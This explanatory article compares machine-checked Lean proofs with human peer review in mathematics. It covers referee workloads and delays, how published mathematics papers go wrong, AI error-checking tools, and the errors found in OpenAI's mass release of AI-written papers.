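# Can AI-Assisted Theorem Proving Produce Reliable Results Faster Than Peer Review Can Check Them?

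## What is the difference between a written proof, a refereed proof and a machine-checked proof?

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning that shows a statement must be true, given agreed starting points. Most proofs appear in papers, in ordinary language mixed with symbols. Mathematicians have long relied on refereeing, or peer review, to catch mistakes. A journal chooses experts to read the paper and advise the editor whether to publish it. A newer method is to write the proof as computer code, which a program then checks. Until recently this took people so much work that only a small number of famous theorems were checked by machine. In 2026 AI systems began to write both papers and code in bulk. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, OpenAI alone released 722 mathematics papers in October, fewer than half of them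 with any code to check.

A written proof is an argument meant for human readers. It is a preprint if it is public but no referee has passed it, and a refereed proof once a journal's referees have accepted it, even if the text has not changed. A machine-checked proof, also called a formal proof, is code in which every step follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so that a program can check it. People, and now AI systems, write and check this code in software called a proof assistant. Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

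About a hundred years ago, before computers, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom, which the rules allow without proof, or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Mathematicians came to treat this as the official definition of a proof. Yet as far as Stepan Nesterov knows (*Can AI truly prove anything?*, 2026), none of them has ever submitted an article in that form. They leave out most of the steps and trust the reader to supply them.

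### One theorem, proved twice

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number is even if it is twice some whole number. In words, the proof goes like this:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2r and b = 2s for some whole numbers r and s. So a + b = 2r + 2s = 2(r + s), which is twice a whole number. Hence a + b is even.

This proof omits the reasons that 2r + 2s equals 2(r + s) and that r + s is a whole number. Nobody would object, because any reader can fill those gaps without noticing them. The gaps in a research paper are wider, and a specialist may need an afternoon to work out a step that the author introduced with "clearly".

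Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves the same theorem in code. With some names changed and the layout slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨r, hr⟩, ⟨s, hs⟩ =>
    Exists.intro (r + s)
      (calc a + b
        _ = 2 * r + 2 * s := by rw [hr, hs]
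        _ = 2 * (r + s)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])
```

The first line defines "even". `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃ k` means "there is a k such that". Lean checks that the line makes grammatical sense. It does, because `n` and `2 * k` are both numbers, so an equation between them can be true or false. Lean cannot check that this is what people mean by "even". If the author had typed 3 instead of 2 throughout, Lean would have accepted a theorem about multiples of three under the same name.

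The formal statement comes next and runs from `theorem` to the second `:=`, after which the proof begins. The statement assumes two numbers `a` and `b`, with proofs `ha` and `hb` that `a` and `b` respectively are even, and claims that `a + b` is even. Lean again checks only the grammar of the statement.

The `match` line unpacks the assumptions. A proof that `a` is even has two parts, a number `r` and a proof `hr` that `a = 2 * r`, and Lean checks that `ha` has this form. It does the same for `hb`, with `s` and `hs`. `Exists.intro (r + s)` then gives `r + s` as the number whose double is `a + b`. The `calc` block proves the remaining equation, `a + b = 2 * (r + s)`, in two steps. The first uses `hr` and `hs` to replace `a` with `2 * r` and `b` with `2 * s`, and Lean checks that both sides are then the same expression. The second uses `Nat.mul_add`, the library theorem that x(y + z) = xy +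 xz for all natural numbers, and Lean checks that it applies with x = 2, y = r and z = s.

So the code explicitly states the distributive law, which the written version used without stating it. Lean establishes that `r + s` is a whole number from the definition of `+`, which takes two natural numbers and returns a natural number.

A machine checker rejects a proof that contains a wrong step, even if the conclusion is true. De Moura (2026) gives an example in *Lean*, a talk on the software of that name. Proving that 3 is odd requires a number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. De Moura offers 2, and Lean rejects the proof at once because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

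### Axioms, the kernel and Mathlib

The command `rw` in the code above is a tactic, a program that builds part of the proof for the author. Tactics can be complex and can have bugs, but nobody has to trust them. Lean translates what the author and the tactics produce into one long expression in a very simple language, and a separate small program, the kernel, checks whether that expression is a valid proof.

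In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Ordinary programming languages also check types, for instance when they reject text where the programmer has declared a number. Lean's kernel does the same kind of check on proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, describes the decisive step, in which the kernel infers from the proof which statement it proves and then tests whether this matches the statement the author claimed. The kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions, and several have. These are useful because a kernel is itself software and can contain faults.

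Proofs in Lean start from the built-in rules of its logic and three standard axioms. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, even without a rule for picking it. The third treats objects grouped into the same class as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Authors can add their own axioms, and a false one would undermine every proof that depends on it, so Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses and lists them with the command `#print axioms`.

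That list also reveals unfinished proofs. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, which helps mathematicians plan a long project because they can state all the intermediate results first and prove them later. But Lean accepts `sorry` for any statement, even a false one, so `theorem nonsense : 1 = 2 := sorry` produces only a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. The word relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which according to Lean's manual can prove anything and is unfit for finished proofs. A theorem's own proof can look complete but rely on an earlier theorem that ends in `sorry`. The editor still puts its blue double check mark beside such a theorem, according to the manual's chapter on Lean proof validation, but `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`.

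Almost everyone who writes proofs in Lean builds on Mathlib rather than starting from the axioms. Mathlib is a shared library whose theorems any later proof can use by name. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, with more than 700 contributors. Human experts review additions, which is the main reason to trust that its definitions mean what their names suggest. Its coverage is uneven. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), it includes most of undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

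Mathlib uses a different definition of even numbers, in which n is even if n = r + r for some r. A tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024) first proves the theorem about sums by hand from this definition, then runs a search command that finds a one-line proof citing an existing library theorem. The two definitions describe the same numbers, but Lean treats them as different statements until somebody proves that they agree. That proof is quick for even numbers but can take serious work for the objects of modern research.

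In autoformalization, AI translates written mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. Hales reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years by hand, whereas Anthropic's autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is mechanical

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts how Hilbert also asked for a procedure that would always finish and determine whether a given statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A computer can search through all possible proofs in order of length, and if the statement has a proof, it will eventually find it. If there is none, the search may go on forever, and someone waiting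 for the result can't tell whether a proof is still to come.

Even where a proof exists, blind search for it is hopeless. If a proof takes 50 steps and ten moves look sensible at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. Checking the right sequence once it has been found takes only 50 inspections, and none of them requires insight because each only checks whether a rule applies.

This lopsidedness lets people accept a formal proof from an untrustworthy source. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on this principle, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, that people who want to believe a proof can ignore any bugs in the search and rely on the checker alone. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician's ten years of work or a language model's millionth guess. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao concludes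 that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Reputation still matters a lot for a written proof, because no mathematician can personally verify every result that new work builds on. People therefore rely on authors they know and journals they trust, a habit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck".

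Checking a proof by machine can take a lot of computing power, at least for proofs as long as those AI now produces. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and he could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What "reliable" and "faster" can mean

Here is another written proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Let a = 2k and b = 2k. Then a + b = 4k = 2(2k), which is even. The theorem is true and each equation is correct, but the proof is wrong because it uses k for both numbers, so it covers only the case where a and b are equal.

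People who call a result reliable may mean that the theorem is true or that the written argument for it is correct. A correct argument guarantees that the theorem is true, but people can also give faulty arguments for true theorems. If a paper contained both the faulty proof above and the earlier Lean code, the code would show beyond reasonable doubt that the theorem holds, but the written proof would still be wrong. Referees read the written argument, so their confidence in the theorem is only as reliable as that reading.

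Referees also judge whether a result is interesting, which Lean does not. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that journals consider separately whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. He pointed out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but no one would want to read about it.

"Faster" is also ambiguous, because we can measure the time until a computer accepts the proof, until referees accept the paper, or until other mathematicians understand the argument. Tao makes much the same division when he asks what mathematicians want from problem solving. Solutions alone are not enough, since anyone in the field with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that someone must verify the solutions, and then the community must be able to understand them.

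A computer can check the proof of the theorem about even numbers in well under a second, and a reader can understand it in perhaps a minute, while referees would never see it. For research, the computer check, a reader's understanding and the referees' approval can be far apart and come in any order. The mathematician Peter Scholze had a written proof of an important theorem and "some small lingering doubts" about it when he challenged Lean's users to formalize it in 2020. De Moura recalls that the team that took this on verified the proof, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze had understood the proof before the computer accepted it, but the team had not. According to Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*, the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 was in Lean's language from the day it became public, so programs could start checking it before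 anyone had understood the argument.

Whether AI can produce reliable results faster than peer review can check them therefore depends on which moments one compares. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, perhaps because another proof relies on it, would naturally compare when the computer accepts the proof with when the referees do. Someone who needs the written argument to be right gains less from the computer's acceptance, since the kernel does not check that argument. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) holds that academic mathematics is about understanding and not just about getting answers. On that view, work remains after both the computer and the referees have finished. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises Tao's worry that the production of proofs may outpace their verification, their explanation and their uptake by other mathematicians.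 Formal proofs help directly only with verification.

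## What do referees check in a mathematics paper, and how long do they take?

Most mathematics journals ask only one referee to check whether a paper is correct. The reading takes a day or two of work, but the author may wait half a year or longer for the result. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, used interviews with 87 editors and eight people who work for publishers to describe how journals handle submissions. Nearly two-thirds of the journals the editors discussed rank in the top quarter of the field, so the account fits good journals better than weak ones.

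### From submission to acceptance

A submission first goes to an editor, who may reject it without consulting anyone. One editor told Greiffenhagen that they rejected 70 or 80 percent of papers this way, and another said only 5 percent.

At the top journals, the editor then asks one or more senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion". They assume the proofs are correct and judge only whether the results are important enough for the journal. One editor expects them to spend one to five minutes on the paper, while another says an expert can get a good idea of its significance in half an hour. Journals adopted this step in the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the number of experts. Before then, authors could wait months or even years for a full report, only to learn that their result was not interesting enough for the journal.

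Papers that pass go to a referee for a full report. Nobody checks the proofs before this stage. Editors often choose a younger mathematician, since senior ones tend to be too busy, and the person who gave the quick opinion may suggest a name. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) report in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* that referees get few instructions besides a deadline. Ideally, the report says whether the result is new, correct and surprising, three questions that go back to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood. But most of a long report is detailed comments on things like typos, unclear passages and steps that need more explanation.

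Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), which draws on the same interviews, explains why editors usually consider one report enough. Checking a proof takes so much work that they see a second report as a waste of a scarce expert's time. They make exceptions for especially noteworthy results and for papers that combine methods from several subfields.

The author then revises the paper, and often the same referee reads it again. This can take several rounds, because filling one gap may create a problem elsewhere. Washington University in St. Louis' *minor revisions* (2026) describes an author who spends three months on what the journal called minor revisions, including a logical gap in the third section. The same referee then recommends rejection. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen about an editor who rejects a paper if the referee still cannot tell after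 three rounds whether the proof is right.

At many top journals the editorial board makes the final decision. Editors at some of them estimate that a paper has an 80 to 90 percent chance of acceptance after a good quick opinion, since they have more or less agreed to take it if it is correct. Editors at others put the chance below half, because the referee judges the paper's importance again. These figures are editors' impressions, as Greiffenhagen could not get statistics. Even an accepted paper may have to wait for publication, at some journals for more than a year.

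### What a referee reads closely

Editors disagree about whether a referee should verify every line. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. When Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, about half expected referees to check all the details of a proof. Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians about how they refereed, and some checked every detail while others trusted certain authors. These are small samples, but the 100 full reports that Greiffenhagen collected vary in the same way. One referee certifies that everything is correct, while another admits to not having checked everything in detail but is comfortable with the overall structure.

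Readers of the published paper cannot tell which kind of referee it had. As Geist and colleagues point out, the reports are anonymous and the journal prints the paper either way. A mathematician who cites the theorem is relying on whatever reading referees gave the paper and the papers it cites.

Referees who do not go line by line look for the main steps of the argument and ask whether they could do each one themselves with known techniques. They may move on if they could, but they slow down if they have no idea how they would do it. Someone who has worked on the same problem already knows where the difficulty lies, and one mathematician whom Greiffenhagen interviewed will open a 70-page paper directly at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed.

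This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, but it leaves the plausible parts of a paper mostly unchecked. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part. The referee would probably have missed an error there, especially since authors also tend to make mistakes in places that look obvious to them.

An author's reputation also affects how closely referees check a paper. They tend to check a newcomer's proofs more carefully than those of someone whose papers have held up for years, and they take more care when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area. One editor said that refereeing would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to a new PhD. The editors justify checking some papers less carefully partly by saying that authors are responsible for correctness, because they know their papers far better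 than anyone else.

This arrangement works less well for AI-written papers. A person can submit a model's proof without understanding it, in which case nobody knows the paper better than the referee does. The author's earlier work is little evidence of the model's reliability, and if the model writes every page in the same confident style, the referee has fewer hints about where to slow down. Referees could read such papers more closely, but that takes more time.

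The problems referees find are often steps they cannot follow, and rarely plain mistakes that destroy the result. The author may have left out too much detail, or the missing step may be false. The referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem spent a whole summer on it. One of them, Nick Katz, kept emailing questions to Wiles, who answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had already sat through Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing the flaw.

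Some of these disputes never get settled, because the author insists that the argument is complete and the referee is unconvinced but cannot point to an error. One person told Greiffenhagen that after working through a paper with a colleague for several weeks, they did not believe it but could not refute it. A formal proof would settle such a dispute in the author's favor, at least on whether the theorem is true, since Lean accepts no missing steps. The referee would learn less from a failed attempt to write one, because the obstacle might be a false step or just a lack of time or skill.

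### Hours of reading, months of waiting

The mathematicians in Greiffenhagen's study said they spend eight to ten hours refereeing an average paper, while studies of other disciplines report two to six hours. Some papers take much longer. One interviewee called 50 hours "not unusual", and another recalled doing nothing but referee a single paper for about six weeks.

Authors wait much longer than that. Geist and colleagues write that they accept a refereeing time of more than six months as normal, and that many think it improper to remind the editor sooner. The American Mathematical Society (2005) tells editors of its journals to agree on a target date with each referee. If there is no decision after 12 months, the editor must write to the author, explain the delay, and offer the chance to withdraw the paper.

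A 2014 study by Vincent Larivière and colleagues compared how long papers in different disciplines took to be published in a journal after appearing on arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their preprints. Mathematics papers took more than a year, the longest of any field studied, while physics papers took less than half a year. These times include revision and printing as well as refereeing, plus any delay between posting a paper and submitting it.

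Some journals are faster. According to Communications in Mathematics' *Statistics*, the journal's median time from submission to acceptance was 102 days in 2025, when it accepted 23 papers and rejected 64. For 2026 so far, the median is 96 days but the average is 119, which suggests that a few papers took much longer than the rest. The journal is small, so its times are weak evidence about the field as a whole, but they show that refereeing can take about three months.

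Even a three-month review is far longer than ten hours of refereeing, so most of the delay must come from waiting for someone to agree to referee the paper, for that person to find a free day, and for the author to revise. A referee who read twice as fast would directly save the author only a few hours, although journals could then review more papers with the same people.

### Kepler and Goldbach

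Very long proofs are hard to referee because there is so much to read. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied partly on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned it twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. The journal published the paper in 2005.

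Hales then set out with a large team to write a formal proof that would also cover the computer calculations, and they finished in 2014. According to Hales, the project produced about 500,000 lines of code and took 20 work-years. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 36,000 hours, or 3,600 times what a referee spends on an average paper. The Kepler proof was far from average, but the comparison shows why journals did not ask authors for formal proofs when people had to write them by hand.

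Hales has also described the problem as a reader, in a passage Geist and colleagues quote about a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren. Almgren spent more than a decade on the proof in the 1970s and early 1980s, and it was not published until 2000. Hales wanted to know whether he could safely cite the theorem, and wrote that he would count himself very fortunate to work through the proof in a year. The alternative was to trust the reputations of the author and the editors.

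The ternary Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, which may repeat, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Harald Helfgott, a number theorist at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof in 2013. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the first version had some problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection reported spending several months on 53 pages of dense but well-written mathematics. At that rate, one person would need years to check Helfgott's proof.

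Helfgott's Goldbach proof passed a formal check in November 2026, 13 years after he announced it, according to a Quanta Magazine article on AI's new ability to translate proofs into code. For both Kepler and Goldbach, the machine check removed doubts about the theorem that years of human reading had not. It did not shorten the written arguments, so anyone who wants to understand Helfgott's proof still has to read all 500 pages.

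### When papers arrive faster than referees can read them

Journals were short of referees before AI wrote research mathematics. Editors complained to Greiffenhagen of "too many papers, not enough referees". A few thought the system was collapsing, though more said it still worked. One senior mathematician received three requests for quick opinions during an hour-long interview.

The number of preprints has since grown quickly. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on its blog (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions doubled in about eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. These totals cover every subject on arXiv, and mathematics may have grown faster or slower. Artificial intelligence, a category within computer science, grew more than sixfold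 between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Other categories roughly doubled overall.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. 闻乐 explains that rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators still have to spend time on them. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap mainly protects arXiv's volunteer moderators, who check whether a paper is suitable for the site but do not referee it.

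A simple calculation shows how long papers would wait for refereeing if journal submissions grew in the same way. Suppose that *a* papers arrive each month and referees can finish only *r*, where *r* < *a*. A queue that starts empty will contain (*a* − *r*)*t* papers after *t* months. A paper that joins it then must wait (*a* − *r*)*t*/*r* months for referees to finish the papers ahead of it. The table uses invented round numbers, with referees finishing 1,000 papers a month.

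| Papers arriving per month | Queue after 12 months | Wait before a referee starts on a new paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | none |
| 1,100 | 1,200 | 1.2 months |
| 1,500 | 6,000 | 6 months |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 12 months |

If arrivals double, as in the last row, the wait grows by a month every month. If arrivals then fell back to 1,000 a month after a year, the 12,000 waiting papers would remain, and every new author would still wait 12 months. To catch up, journals would need to referee more papers than they received or drop some.

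Real journals mostly avoid such queues by rejecting more papers before anyone checks them. In the last row, editors could keep up by rejecting 1,000 of the 2,000 papers immediately or after a quick opinion. Something like this was already happening before AI. One editor told Greiffenhagen that a journal that used to reject 70 percent of its submissions now rejects 90 percent. The remaining papers then get their reports on time, but a smaller share of all papers gets a proper reading. Quick rejections also encourage people to try a top journal first, since they lose little time if it rejects them, and each attempt takes up additional expert attention.

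OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Refereeing each one once, at eight to ten hours per paper, would take one person about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work. Thousands of mathematicians could manage that between them if any of them could referee any paper. But one editor told Greiffenhagen that for some papers, "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details, so those papers may have to wait even when other mathematicians have time to spare.

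## How often are refereed papers, preprints and AI-written papers wrong?

A paper can be wrong because of one mistyped letter or because its main theorem is false. An error rate that treats the two alike is little help in deciding whether to rely on a paper, so the table sorts mistakes into five grades by what it takes to fix them.

| Grade | Example | What it takes to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Misprint | "2r + 2s = 2(r + t)", where t should be s | Readers correct it without stopping |
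| Missing assumption | "Every prime number is odd" | The author adds "greater than 2" |
| Repairable gap | The proof about sums of even numbers that uses k for both numbers | The author uses two letters, and the rest of the argument survives |
| Fatal error, true theorem | "16/64 = 1/4, because the sixes cancel" | Someone has to find a different proof |
| False theorem | "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" | Nothing fixes it |

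The last example is real. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that Marin Mersenne believed 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. In 1903 Frank Cole published its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

A theorem with a missing assumption is false as printed, but the author usually had the assumption in mind. In one set of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the best journals in the field, seven lacked an assumption they needed.

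It can take a long time to tell a repairable gap from a fatal error. Katz's question exposed a flaw in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody knew whether it could be repaired until Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way around it about a year later.

### Wrong proofs of true theorems

Mathematicians' guesses about their own error rate vary widely. According to Richard Hamming, Ralph Boas thought that most new results were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Boas had edited *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that reviews newly published papers. A mathematician friend of the researcher Anders Sandberg guessed that about 1 percent of papers were badly flawed. Both remarks are hearsay, and the two men may have been thinking of mistakes of different severity. Branwen, who collected the remarks, calls his evidence anecdotal and found little else on how often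 published proofs are wrong.

The anecdotes agree more closely that a theorem is usually true even when its proof is wrong. In a story Gian-Carlo Rota told, the editors of David Hilbert's collected papers found that the originals were full of errors, some of them serious. They hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. She could repair everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove the hypothesis from the usual axioms.

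One likely reason is that mathematicians have usually tried examples and compared the statement with similar theorems before they write a proof, so they have good grounds to believe the statement even if the proof has an error.

Many papers can therefore have wrong proofs while few have false theorems. If a share *w* of papers have a wrong proof, and a share *q* of those also have a false theorem, then the share of all papers with a false theorem is *w* × *q*. For example, if *w* is one half, which is Boas's figure, and *q* is one in ten, which is an invented value, then 5 percent of papers have a false theorem.

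Wrong proofs of true theorems are the hardest mistakes to catch. A false theorem may eventually conflict with an example or another theorem, but a true theorem has no counterexamples, so somebody has to find the bad step by reading the proof. Isaac Newton gave two arguments for the correct answer to a probability problem, and one of them was completely wrong. According to the historian Stephen Stigler, the wrong argument was still fooling readers more than 250 years later.

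### Why retractions understate error

Retractions are easier to count than errors, but very few errors lead to a retraction. Someone has to notice the mistake and convince the author or the journal of it. Even then, authors who can repair the proof usually publish a correction instead. Some fix the mistake in a later paper without saying so, and on a preprint server they can upload a new version.

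Many specialists never report the errors they find. The philosopher Haim Gaifman wrote in 2004 that small groups of experts notice errors in their own area, many of which go unheeded. Sometimes the only public record of an error is a remark in someone else's book. One page of Thomas Jech's *The Axiom of Choice* (1973) has footnotes about four earlier claims that had failed. Jech notes that one author withdrew his claim and another published corrections. For the other two, he says only that a construction cannot be completed and that a method appears unsatisfactory. A count of retractions and corrections could easily miss both.

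Retraction counts also include papers that journals withdrew for plagiarism or faked reviews, even though the mathematics may be correct. Correction counts are hard to interpret because a journal that prints many corrections may have careless authors or unusually attentive readers.

### AI systems as error hunters

An alternative is to have an AI system read many papers and flag mistakes. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, did this for mathematics papers on arXiv, using a system he developed with help from GPT-5 and Claude. In the examples he prints, the system writes its own proof of a result, compares it with the paper's, and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong".

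It flagged errors in 4,917 of 48,996 papers across five fields, or 10 percent. The rate was 13.6 percent for 403 papers that arXiv files under history and overview, 11.4 percent for 20,666 on dynamical systems, 9.6 percent for 23,761 on numerical analysis, 6.1 percent for 3,720 on category theory and 3.6 percent for 446 on geometric topology.

These figures call for a lot of caution. Rivin gives the total as over 37,000 papers in his abstract but over 65,000 in his conclusion. He also gives category theory an error rate of 0 percent in some passages. More importantly, he doesn't report how many of the flagged errors a person confirmed. He says only that he started with mathematics because, as a mathematician, he could better validate the output.

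His examples show why confirmation matters. The system flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, the 18th-century mathematician, but in four cases it judged its own proof to be wrong as well. One of those four papers is about infinite sums of powers of *x*. The system argues against Euler using the sum with exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which does equal (1 + *x*)/(1 − *x*³). It then describes the gaps between these exponents as unbounded, although none is larger than 2.

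The flags also mix problems of different severity. The system counts one of the Euler papers as an error because it is "incomplete". It faults Dirichlet's famous paper on prime numbers partly for stating some standard relations without proof, which a referee would call a gap at most, and Rivin himself notes that the main theorem remains valid.

To turn a rate of flagged papers into a rate of wrong papers, one needs to know how often the flags are right and how much they miss. Suppose a system flags a share *f* of all papers. Let *p* be its precision, the share of flagged papers that really are wrong, and *r* its recall, the share of wrong papers that it flags. The wrong papers it catches then make up *f* × *p* of the total. Since these are a share *r* of all the wrong papers, the true share of wrong papers is

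*e* = *f* × *p* / *r*.

Rivin's *f* is about 10 percent, but Rivin gives no estimate of *p* or *r*. The true rate would be 13 percent if *p* were 80 percent and *r* 60 percent, but 2.5 percent if *p* were 20 percent and *r* 80 percent.

His figures also can't show how many errors refereeing removes, because he does not separate arXiv papers that later pass a journal's referees from those that never do.

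In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar tool more carefully on papers from their own field, machine learning. They ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers that had passed review at three leading venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99 percent of the papers. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83 percent. To estimate recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them.

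They judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive, which includes invalid proofs and wrong formulas in main results. The share is probably lower in papers generally, because they sampled only papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantive. Most of the other mistakes were errors such as wrong cross-references and typos in formulas.

Machine-learning papers contain experiments as well as proofs, and their reviewers work to conference deadlines, so these rates should not be applied to mathematics. But the study does show that the error rate depends heavily on how serious a mistake must be to count. The checker flagged at least one mistake in nearly every paper, but flagged a potentially substantive one in 24 to 36 percent of papers, depending on the venue.

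### Errors that turn up during formalization

Formalization also reveals errors, and AI has recently made it possible to formalize a large body of published work. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process. According to the company, all were minor and correctable.

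These errors are repairable gaps or milder on the scale above. They average about two per paper, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many other papers Axiom checked and found no errors in. It is still encouraging that such a large and intricate argument turned out to be sound.

Specialists had already repaired the worst known problem, a gap in the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one case relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled that case in 2004, and their repair took two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

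This kind of evidence is also biased, because the errors found during a successful formalization are always ones that somebody could fix or avoid. If Axiom had run into a fatal error and found no way around it, it would have had no complete formal proof to announce.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

The largest body of AI-written mathematics so far is the set of 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026, all written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

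*On mass-produced math*, an independent review by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. By its count, the model fully solved 63 percent of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of OpenAI's release, quotes the company's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

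OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, because of a sign error, as described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize.

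The argument depended on the wrong sign, and OpenAI had no repair, so the error counts as fatal, at least for now. It would have been only a misprint if the rest of the calculation had used the right sign. The theorems may still be true, because the failure of one proof doesn't show that a statement is false.

OpenAI revised 14 other papers. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the changes ranged from updating an outdated citation and clarifying assumptions to correcting statements and repairing proofs. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to correct mistakes promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

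OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers, or 0.4 percent, and including the 14 revisions raises the share to 2.4 percent. These are minimum figures, because OpenAI made the withdrawals within a day, long before anyone could have refereed all the papers. Xena's post of November 12, five weeks later, still mentions only the same three. That could mean the other papers are good or that few people have read them closely.

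Some mathematicians do not want to read the papers. On October 7 an association of professional mathematicians called their release a display of power rather than scholarship and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that Terence Tao reposted the statement. If mathematicians ignore the papers, few errors will be found, even if the papers contain many.

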